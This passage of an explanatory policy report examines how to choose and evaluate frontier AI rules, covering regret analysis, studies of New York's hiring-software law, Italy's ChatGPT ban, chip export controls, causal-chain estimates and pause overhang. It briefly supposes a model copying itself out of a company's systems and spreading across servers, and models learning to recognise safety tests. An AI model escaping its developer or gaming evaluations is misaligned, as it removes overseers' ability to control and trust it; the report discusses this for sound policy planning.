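A fixed floor and regret work well together. A government could first reject any policy that scores below 30 in any future, then compare the remaining policies with each other by regret. In the example, the floor removes the ban and the option of no new rules, and reporting beats approval whether or not anyone proposes a ban. If reporting scores only 5 in the dangerous future, it falls below the floor and only approval remains. Someone still has to choose the floor, and none of the policies would pass a floor of 45.

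### Who chooses the futures?

If the legislature leaves the dangerous future out of the table, the option of adding no new rules ranks best, with zero regret. Lempert and colleagues accept that a few hand-picked scenarios can look arbitrary or biased, so they use a computer to generate many more.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example. David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology, alone and together, in 1,611 futures. A tax combined with subsidies did better than a tax alone when severe climate damage and slow market adoption of new technology were both fairly likely. The analysts then used a computer to search for plausible futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

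But a computer can vary only what people have put into the model. Robalino and Lempert also kept only futures that matched fifty years of economic history, and nobody has fifty years of data on frontier AI to rule out absurd futures. Someone has to decide whether to include a future in which a president uses the approval agency against political opponents, or one in which AI kills everyone within two years, and leaving one out as too implausible is itself a rough judgment of probability.

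People can agree to test a policy in a possible future without agreeing on how likely that future is. Supporters of Casado and supporters of Bernie Sanders could each name the futures they fear, and analysts could test every policy in all of them. Neither side could then fairly complain that the study ignored its concerns, though they might still argue about the scores.

### When a compromise fails in the worst future

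People who expect a catastrophe unless AI is strictly limited may suspect that policies called "robust" are half-measures. Governments do tend to neglect the worst cases. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* observes that US policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind shocks such as the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those shocks might take.

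A proper regret analysis should expose a half-measure that does nothing in the worst future, since reporting loses if its score there falls below 10. The method also doesn't always favour the middle option. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes climate policies that are each best under one set of assumptions, tests them under the others and chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret. Planning for uncertainty this way led to faster emissions cuts.

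Supporters also reply that a government can start with a moderate policy and tighten it when danger signs appear, as the water agency planned to do. This works only if the signs appear in time. Suppose reporting alone scores 5 in the dangerous future, and Congress adds an automatic switch to approval when a specified warning sign appears. The law might score 55 if the sign appears in time, but it still scores 5 if it doesn't. Its maximum regret is therefore still 55, and approval from the start is still the choice under minimax regret.

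The forum post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* also raises the worry that, where everyone has reasons to keep information secret, a signal may appear only when it is already time to act. The incidents of 2026 gave early warnings, but some became public only months later. The water agency could check its figures every five years because aquifers change slowly. A regulator of frontier AI would probably have to check every few months and would depend on companies for much of the data.

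In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) considers what to do once a signal appears. AI companies' safety policies already set triggers for stronger safeguards, but they mostly govern each company's decisions about its own models. If a model copied itself out of a company's systems and spread through other firms' servers, the companies and officials involved might discuss a joint response for the first time during the crisis.

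Mengesha proposes a public registry to prevent this. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's plans would be checked against each other for gaps and conflicts. Participants might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

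A trigger that is too sensitive causes false alarms, and people stop trusting it, while one that is not sensitive enough lets harm build up unnoticed. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague because vagueness helps them in negotiations. The registry therefore needs real penalties, or companies will file plans that commit them to very little.

### No full study of frontier AI yet

Nobody appears to have published a full computational study of frontier AI policy using Robust Decision Making. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* called the suitability of such methods for frontier AI "largely untested". *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* reported having seen no computational work of this kind in AI governance and proposed a consultancy to do it.

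Several projects pursue the same aim without the computation. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governance should not depend on a single forecast of progress to 2030, and that officials should keep revising their controls as evidence arrives. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a strategy for the race to AGI that is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes.

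Others test policies by imagining one future in detail. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, recommends writing out a plausible scenario in which a policy makes the world better. It says that many proposals fail at this step. RAND ran the same two-hour crisis exercise, "Robot Insurgency", four times, each with a different group of 10 to 16 people. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI for the attack. This is a weakness in any response plan, and four runs were enough to find it. But a few runs of one scenario can't show how often a policy would fail, or under which combinations of conditions.

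The main obstacle to a full study is building the model. The water agency's analysts knew a good deal about how rain becomes groundwater, but no one has a comparable account of how an approval law changes the chance of an attack. Researchers have begun to simulate the effects of AI policies, and a first study could use that work to answer a narrow question, such as how long a review should last. Even with rough numbers, it could show whether the answer depends more on the speed of AI progress, the accuracy of tests or the delay before rival AI models catch up. If several groups used the same simulation model, though, they might all make the same mistake.

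### Approval that can change course

On this view, a permanent approval requirement that treats every advanced model alike is a poor choice because it would be too burdensome if AI turns out to be safe. The MONITOR Act would be more robust if Congress specified in advance how the requirement would loosen or tighten. Reviews might become shorter after two years in which evaluators found few serious problems, and longer if agents broke into other organisations' systems more often per million runs.

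Suppose such a law scored 60 in all three futures. Its maximum regret would be 30, compared with 50 for a fixed approval requirement. Reporting rules would do better still, with a maximum regret of 20, if officials could be trusted to act on the reports. If they couldn't, the maximum regret of reporting rules would be 55, and the flexible approval law would be better. The choice between the two therefore depends mostly on whether officials would act on what companies report.

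The FRONTIER Act combines parts of both approaches. Supporters of robust policies would want Congress to specify which findings should lead the government to block a model, so that officials don't have to decide this during a crisis.

They would also test each bill in futures its sponsors may not have considered. If AI advanced quickly, for example, the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would have to cover the 18 months before most of its other measures began. Congress could run an exercise before the vote to see whether those powers would be enough.

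## What measured effects of existing AI policies show

In the regret example, the choice between reporting rules and approval depended on whether reporting deserved a score of 40 or 5 in a dangerous future. Ideally, such a score would come from experience with real rules. By late 2026, researchers had studied a city law on hiring software, a set of promises to the White House, a national ban on ChatGPT, a limit on training data and US controls on chips. We can learn a fair amount from these studies about whether companies follow rules and what restrictions cost, but very little about whether the policies make anyone safer.

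### Counting who complies

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students looked for these documents in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

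The small number of audits may not mean that most employers are breaking the law. The law covers software only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An employer without an audit might use no such software, might give its output too little weight for the law to apply, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The compliance rate among covered employers would be about half if 10% of the 267 employers used covered software, but only about 7% if 80% did.

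The published audits are also poor evidence about bias. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination under a rule of thumb in US employment law. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. But employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, because publishing them gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8.

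The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency in charge. That agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, adds that outside researchers had already identified the 32 companies as ones that published audits, so the review couldn't catch an employer that had published nothing. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to see such evidence if most complaints weren't reaching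 it.

Weak enforcement changes what a law is worth to the people it is supposed to protect. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple rule for a company that cares only about money. It complies if:

cost of complying < chance of a penalty × (fine + damage to reputation)

New York's maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. If the agency notices one violation in 17, the expected fine is at most about $32,000, and probably less for an employer that publishes nothing. If it noticed half, the expected fine could reach about $274,000 under the same law.

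The students' search and the Comptroller's audit had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether the law reduced discrimination. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using the software for New York jobs. The law did change that employer's hiring process, but the change helped applicants only if the recruiters who took over were less biased than the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit recruiters.

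*Null Compliance* concludes that the law's design makes its effect on discrimination impossible to know. The documents the law produces can't show that effect, but other methods could have. For example, researchers could have sent matched fictitious applications to employers in New York and a similar city before and after enforcement began in July 2023, then compared the changes in how often each demographic group got an interview.

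Voluntary promises are hard to evaluate for similar reasons. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. On model weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

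A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may protect its model weights well and have good reasons not to describe how, and some of the companies hardly develop models at all. A high score doesn't show that a promise changed what a company did. OpenAI, for example, may have promised to test its models because it was already testing them. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores. This would make sense if the companies most willing to promise were already doing much of what they promised.

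Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, so that outsiders can see whether they changed their behaviour. This would help, though each company would be judging for itself what it would have done without the commitments. Scores from before July 2023 would have been more useful. Seven companies signed that month and eight more in September, so researchers could have checked whether the first seven improved sooner. But two months leaves little time for a difference to appear, and the first seven volunteered to sign early, so they may already have differed from the other eight.

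### What restrictions cost

Researchers have had more success in measuring costs. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. The ban was sudden and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries. They used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every action. The method, called difference-in-differences, is the one Card and Krueger used for the minimum wage:

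effect = change in Italy − change in the comparison countries

Less than three weeks after Italy's ChatGPT ban began, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers had fallen by around 50% for two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found no clear change in overall output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer period and found a fall of 6.4%.

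| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban studied | First two working days | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Main outcome | Releases of finished software | Whether a user did any productive work that day | New projects, saved changes and proposed changes |
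| Result | Down about 50% | No clear change | Down 6.4% |

The 50% figure applied only to software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Such a user had a 2.4% chance of releasing software on a given day, which the ban appeared to lower by 1.2 percentage points. The main results covered four outcomes for two groups of users over two periods, and this was the only one of the 16 estimates that was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect, 16 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.8 false positives on average. Releases were the researchers' preferred measure, so they didn't just pick the best-looking result, but a legislator who had relied on the early figure would have greatly overestimated the ban's harm.

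The two later analyses also disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days without ChatGPT. They suggest that ChatGPT's code was often wrong and beginners couldn't spot the mistakes. Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised productivity most for beginners. They argue that four days is too short because a cycle of planning, writing and testing software takes longer. That is a good reason to prefer their estimate, although a longer period also gives other differences between the countries, such as public holidays, more time to affect the result.

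All three analyses measured the effect of a ban that people could partly get around. Italians searched Google much more for tools that hide a user's location, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The results are also out of date. A chatbot of early 2023 could help with a few lines of code, while the agents of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a programmer a day or more. A similar ban would probably do far more harm now.

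Nobody measured whether privacy improved, which was the regulator's goal. Comparing Italy with France might not have revealed an improvement. If OpenAI changed its practices across Europe to satisfy the Italian authority, French users would have gained as much as Italians, and the comparison would show no effect.

The same method can test a company's own policy. In August 2024 LinkedIn began using members' data by default to train generative AI. That October, after Hong Kong's privacy commissioner raised concerns, it stopped using data from Hong Kong members but kept using data from Singapore members. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, compares firms in the two cities for a year before and a year after the change. Relative to Singapore, staff turnover in Hong Kong rose by about 15%, and employers advertised vacancies for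 3.4 days (11%) longer. The share of advertised jobs that the researchers could match to a new employee fell by 5.7%. They conclude that LinkedIn became worse at matching people with jobs when it had less data to train on.

The best evidence for this is that the share of matched jobs recovered after LinkedIn resumed using Hong Kong data in November 2025. Any other explanation would have to account for both the fall and the recovery. The study has hundreds of thousands of monthly observations of firms, but it compares only two cities, so anything else that affected jobs in Hong Kong but not Singapore after October 2024 could have produced the same result. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they added Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to the comparison, which makes another cause less likely, but they couldn't observe whether LinkedIn's algorithms had got worse.

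The estimated effect also seems too large. When LinkedIn first began training on members' data, monthly turnover appeared to fall immediately by about 0.4 percentage points in both cities, from an average of 1.4%. A quiet change to a privacy setting is unlikely to have stopped more than a quarter of all hiring and departures. A seasonal pattern is a more likely cause, and that part of the analysis had no comparison group that could have revealed one. When the researchers compared the United States and Britain with the European Union, where LinkedIn couldn't use the data, the difference was only 0.05 points, a quarter of the Hong Kong estimate. The restriction may well have made hiring somewhat harder, but the 15% estimate is probably too high.

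### Export controls and a missing China

US controls on AI chips are the most consequential AI policy researchers have tried to evaluate, and the hardest to assess. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. A broader rule issued in January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. The government rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026), so evaluators could not measure their impact.

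The effect of export controls on chip suppliers is the easiest to see. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that the controls bring no durable advantage, puts Nvidia's lost sales to China at $8 billion in one quarter. That figure overstates the cost to Nvidia if it could use some of the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for other customers. The paper also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation at affected firms, but thirty companies are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

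Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China despite export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide for an evaluator to say how much computing power the policy has denied to Chinese companies. The controls work only if officials can find out who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments that pass through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

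The controls may also have changed what Chinese developers work on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted forks, the copies programmers make of a shared project to build on it. Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per language-model project associated with China and by 0.012 per project associated with the United States. The difference is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards techniques that need less computing power.

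Other events make this hard to interpret. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first controls, and did not offer it in China. This gave Chinese programmers, but not American ones, a second reason to turn to open models. The Chinese government had also encouraged open-source software for years. Jin and colleagues found the largest differences around announcements about chips, which makes ChatGPT less likely to explain the whole pattern. They rightly describe the result as an association.

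DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came close to the best American ones, and critics of the export controls often cite them. DeepSeek trained both on Nvidia's H800 chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The models are good evidence that Chinese engineers can do a lot with slightly weaker chips, and that the 2022 rules left a large gap. They are much weaker evidence about the October 2023 rules, which restricted the H800 too.

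The deeper dispute is over what China would have done without controls. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. If they would otherwise have been two months behind, the controls have slowed China by five months. If they would have been twelve months behind, because Chinese companies would have kept buying American chips and had less reason to economise, the controls have sped China up by five months. Both sides can therefore accept the same measured gap and still disagree about whether the policy worked. Jin and colleagues' results make it more plausible that the controls redirected Chinese effort, but they don't show that China is further ahead than it would have been without them.

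Like Italy's ban, the licence requirement on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 began suddenly, which can make a policy's effects easier to study. But it left researchers no unaffected country to use for comparison. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those working legally in the United States. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Researchers could still compare companies that had relied on those models with similar companies that used a competitor's.

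### Telling a law's effects from the technology's

Governments tend to regulate AI while its use is growing quickly, so changes that follow a law may be due to the technology rather than the law. For example, ChatGPT was released a month after the chip controls.

Researchers can plan in advance to separate the effects of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 from those of generative AI. The Act's main duties begin in 2026 and 2027, just as Indian firms take up the technology. Darapaneni and colleagues propose seven studies of the Act, including one that compares the profits of Indian firms with those of similar firms in countries whose rules didn't change. They warn that AI must have spread in the same way among the foreign firms. Otherwise researchers would mistake differences caused by AI for effects of the Act.

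A made-up example shows how large this error can be. Suppose that each 10-point rise in the share of firms using AI adds 1 percentage point to average profit margins, and that the share rises by 30 points in India and 40 points in the comparison countries. Margins then rise by 3 points in India and 4 points in the comparison countries, so the Act appears to have lowered Indian margins by 1 point even if it had no effect.

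Adjusting for AI use to fix this can create the opposite error. Suppose the Act caused half of the 10-point gap in AI use by making firms nervous about what they could do with personal data. Its true effect on margins is then −0.5 points. The simple comparison gives −1, and the adjusted one gives 0 because it removes the effect that the Act had through AI use. To get the right answer, the evaluator has to find out why Indian firms adopted AI more slowly, perhaps by asking them.

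The problem is worse for rules on frontier models. Data protection law covers a fairly stable activity, but frontier models a year after a rule takes effect can do things that earlier ones could not. Harm might fall because of safeguards that developers would have added anyway, or rise despite a useful law because agents became more capable.

### Start dates and thresholds

A government can make a law easier to evaluate by having different groups of companies start at different times, so that the late starters provide a comparison for the early ones. For example, a regulator could draw lots to decide which of 200 companies must begin reporting security tests in January and which in July. For six months, both groups could buy the same AI models and would face the same attackers, so the spread of AI should affect them about equally. The difference in break-ins between the groups would be a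 fair estimate of the rule's early effect.

The comparison ends in July, so it can't capture effects that take years. Companies that know they are next may also prepare early, which would make the rule look weaker than it is. The comparison also requires that the rule reach some companies before others. India's Act phases in its duties, but if a duty begins for all Indian firms on the same day, evaluators still need foreign firms for comparison. The EU gives models already on the market a later deadline, but comparing them with newer models is of little use because the two groups differ in many other ways.

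Researchers can also compare firms just above and just below a legal threshold, a method economists call regression discontinuity. Under the Indian Act, the government can designate some organisations as "significant" handlers of data, with extra duties such as a yearly independent audit. If it designates them by size, firms just above the threshold should be much like firms just below it, apart from the extra duties. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest comparing how often the two groups suffer data breaches and how many products they launch.

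Comparing firms just above and just below a regulatory threshold fails if firms can choose which side to be on. A company that expects to cross the threshold next year might split in two, and the firms just below it would then include those most eager to avoid the rule. The method also needs many firms. If 10% of firms just below the threshold have a serious breach each year, and the extra duties halve that rate, an evaluator would need about 430 firms on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

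Frontier AI has far fewer developers than that, and only a few companies could be close to the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. Thresholds and staggered dates are therefore much more promising for evaluating rules on the thousands of businesses that use AI than rules on frontier developers. For those developers, a regulator would have to compare models or individual reviews rather than companies.

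### Why the costs appear first

The studies of New York's law and the White House commitments measured compliance. The studies of Italy's ban and LinkedIn's restriction measured economic costs, and the research on chip controls measured lost sales and changes in what developers do. None measured a reduction in catastrophic risk. It would be hard for even a perfect study to do so, because a decade without a catastrophe is likely whether or not a law works.

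This record may make regulation look worse than it is. Companies bear costs quickly and record them in their accounts, while many benefits go to people outside those companies. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that research based only on firms' results will miss these benefits, and that studies of European privacy law already tend to focus on firms. Studies can also miss benefits that reach other countries, as better privacy after Italy's ban might have, and attacks that were prevented. A legislator who added up the published estimates would conclude that AI rules mostly do harm, whether or not they do.

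New York's law gives some support to people who want strong evidence before a costly law is passed, because after two years in force there was little sign that employers followed it or that applicants benefited. But hiring discrimination happens every day, and researchers still don't know whether the law reduced it. If proof is this slow to arrive for a common harm, a government that demands the same proof for a rare catastrophe may never act. It would need to accept evidence about intermediate steps instead, such as how often evaluators find planted abilities in test models.

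These cases also give evidence on how hard AI rules are to undo, which was the main reason the earlier calculation favoured waiting. Italy lifted its ban within a month, and the US government dropped its three-tier chip rule after four months. Officials had imposed both measures and could reverse them more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute, so neither case shows that the MONITOR Act would be easy to remove.

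New York's law is harder for advocates of evidence-producing rules to explain, because it is close to what they recommend. It requires only audits, publication and notice, and doesn't ban any software or limit bias. It produced little evidence because employers decided whether it applied to them, the city kept no central register of audits, and an honest report could help someone sue. Casper and colleagues' list addresses much of this through registration, officials' access to documents and the comparison of documents in court. New York's experience is therefore a reason for legislatures to keep those measures rather than pass only the reporting duty.

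A reporting law also needs a clear test of who has to report. SB 53 uses computing power and revenue. Outsiders can estimate these better than they can judge how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, which helps determine whether New York requires an audit. If the companies covered by SB 53 were known, a missing report would be evidence of a violation, whereas a missing audit in New York is not.

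### An approval law that someone could evaluate

Congress could borrow the Comptroller's method for the MONITOR Act. The most informative result from New York came when a second team repeated the agency's reviews and found at least 17 potential problems where the agency had found one. A separate body could re-evaluate a random sample of approved frontier models without knowing the original evaluators' conclusions. If it often found dangerous abilities that they had missed, Congress would learn within months that approval offered little protection. Agreement between the teams would be less informative, since both might use tests that the models had learned to recognise.

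Evaluators would also need a baseline of incident reports from before approval began and a record of the informal federal testing that companies already go through. Congress could then start approval for one hazard before another, for example for help with cyberattacks six months before help with biological weapons. If evaluators tested developers' safeguards against both hazards throughout, they could check whether the safeguards improved faster for the hazard already subject to approval. This would be weaker evidence than a lottery, because safeguards can improve at different rates for other reasons, but it would compare the same companies and models over the same months.

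## Whether effects can be predicted through long causal chains

A regulator can make those comparisons only once a law is in force. Before that, Congress has to predict what the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would do, and the prediction runs through at least six links:

1. Congress passes the law.
2. The law covers the models that turn out to be dangerous.
3. Tests detect the danger.
4. Officials refuse approval or demand changes.
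5. The developer complies, without moving the danger somewhere else.
6. Rivals elsewhere don't release something just as dangerous.

### How doubts multiply

As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the six links in a causal chain has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that the whole chain holds is then 0.8^6, or 26.2%. If success is worth 100 and failure is worth 0, the expected benefit is 26.2.

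Side effects often need fewer links. Approval delays useful models if Congress passes the law and reviews turn out to be slow. If the delay costs 40 and both links hold with a probability of 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8² × 40 = 25.6. The law comes out barely ahead, and a small change in the probabilities reverses the result:

| Probability of each link | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
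| 0.75 | 17.8 | 22.5 | −4.7 |
| 0.80 | 26.2 | 25.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.85 | 37.7 | 28.9 | +8.8 |

The law's expected benefits equal its expected harms when each link holds with a probability of about 0.795. Nobody can estimate to within a percentage point how likely officials are to defy a company with billions at stake, so on these numbers an analyst couldn't tell whether the law does more good than harm.

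A senator deciding how to vote can leave out the probability that the law passes, because its passage is a link in both chains. The expected benefit is then 32.8 and the expected loss 32, so the benefit is still slightly larger. A charity deciding whether to spend a year lobbying for the bill has to include that probability.

Better tests raise the benefit without raising the loss. If tests detected danger 95% of the time instead of 80%, the expected benefit would rise to 31.1 and the net gain would rise from 0.6 to 5.5.

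### Links that hold or fail together

The 26% figure depends on the links being independent, and they probably aren't. A government that can hire good evaluators is also more likely to write a sensible law and enforce it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government is capable. If it is, each link has a 95% chance of holding, and if it isn't, each has a 65% chance. Each link's overall chance of holding is still 80%, but the whole chain now has a 41% chance of holding. The expected benefit rises to 40.5, while the expected loss from the side effect rises only to 26.5.

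When one link holds, another can become less likely to hold. If officials often refuse approval, the fourth link is more likely to hold, but developers have more reason to launch abroad, which makes the sixth less likely to hold. In the extreme case, at least one link fails in every possible future, so the chain never holds. Six links that each hold 80% of the time are therefore consistent with any probability of success from 0 to 80%. An analyst who only asks experts about each link separately will miss this, so it is better to ask how likely each link is to hold if the earlier ones have held.

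Most links can also partly work. If a link that fails still lets half of the effect through, it passes on 90% on average. The expected benefit is then 0.9^6 × 100 = 53.1 and the expected loss is 0.9² × 40 = 32.4, so the law looks much better. But partial success doesn't always bring proportionate benefits. A law that covers four-fifths of dangerous models may prevent far fewer than four-fifths of attacks, because attackers can choose a model it doesn't cover.

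### Covering the right models and holding back rivals

A law can use a computing power threshold to cover the right models if the most capable models also use the most computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that this tended to be true in early 2024. Efficient models such as DeepSeek R1 have since made computing power a less reliable indicator of capability.

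The last link depends on how long a country can hold back before a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes longer than six months. The paper assumes a catch-up time of 12 months, taken from an AI Futures Project estimate, and calculates from that that about 81% of the follower's progress must at first come from the leader. An approval law would use up less of the lead than a halt because it delays releases while research continues.

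In Gan's scenario, some domestic rules make the leader safer but the world more dangerous. One caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, and another requires developers to use older models for their AI research. Both slow the leader most in the late stages, when the follower can catch up by building a highly capable but less safe system. Rules that reserve a minimum share of computing power for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly across the stages.

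The results also depend on an assumption about when the danger ends, which nobody can test in advance. If it ends as soon as one country has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country then protects everyone, a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it reaches the same point, the chance is 79%.

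### A weak rule that makes products less safe

Companies' responses can also reverse a policy's effect. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a game with three players: a regulator, a developer that makes a general-purpose model, and a deployer that adapts it for a specialised use such as medical screening. They move in this order:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both.
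2. The developer and the deployer agree how to share revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to build in, or quits.
4. The deployer adds more safety, or quits. If either company quits, both earn nothing.

Safer products bring in more revenue, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. If they share revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

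| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the deployer only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 |
| Safety added by the deployer | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Deployer's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 |

Without a rule, the developer invests in safety because a safer product earns more. Under the rule, the deployer has to reach 0.49 or leave the market, so the developer can spend nothing on safety and leave all the investment to the deployer. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. At the bottom of that range, safety falls by a quarter.

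Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple version of the game, some weak rule on deployers will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, but a minimum at or above the unregulated level of safety can't. Regulating both companies can leave everyone better off. With minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer, final safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25, because each can rely on the other to meet its minimum.

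They also solved 49,686 versions of a richer game, in which companies choose performance as well as safety, and found that weak rules could backfire there too. The versions differ only in the minimums and the revenue split, so their large number is not evidence about real companies. The model also leaves out competition between developers and assumes that everyone obeys the rule. Most importantly, it assumes that customers pay for safety. If they don't, neither company invests in safety without a rule, so a weak rule can't reduce that investment. This limits the result's relevance to catastrophic risk, because most victims of an engineered pathogen would not be the developer's customers.

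The result is a bigger problem for people who, like Casado, would regulate the uses of AI but not its development. It is not a good argument against the MONITOR Act, which puts the duty on the developer.

### Does a pause store up a sudden jump?

Critics of a pause argue that it could cause the sudden change its supporters fear. Suppose a government stops developers from training stronger models for some years, while chipmakers keep making more and better chips. When the pause ends, developers can use all that computing power at once, and AI improves very quickly. People call this stored potential an overhang. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such rapid improvement, so a pause that makes it more likely would probably do more harm than good.

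The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Between 2010 and early 2024, the computing power used to train the largest models doubled about every six months. If the available computing power kept growing at that rate during a pause, it would double in six months and grow 16-fold in two years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds that general capabilities rarely jump, and that the sharp gains it examined on particular tests came with about ten times more training computation. A tenfold increase would take about 20 months, so on this evidence a short pause is unlikely to cause a sharp jump but a two-year pause might.

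*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, research and supporting infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field, so progress after the pause would still face several bottlenecks. This reply is good if the pause makes AI much less profitable, but weaker if companies can keep selling their existing models, because they would still need more chips to serve customers. Sanders's draft moratorium on new data centres would avoid much of this problem by limiting computing power directly.

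History provides little support for a large jump after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are none, though the discussion of the post identifies a partial case in land speed records and a possible one in the US navy between the world wars. But these are weak comparisons, because people usually put little effort into a technology while it is at a standstill, whereas well-funded AI companies would be ready to start again immediately after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a developer that resumes larger training runs would only return to its old rate of progress or would jump to where it would have been without the pause.

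*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates what would happen if a developer did catch up. At full speed, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months. A 12-month pause at the start lets computing power quadruple. By the paper's formula, the developer then needs only about 11 months instead of 18, so it finishes about five months later than it would have without the pause.

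This makes the pause safer. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75%, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, because the developer waits with a fairly safe early model and then spends less time with the dangerous later ones. But a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk.

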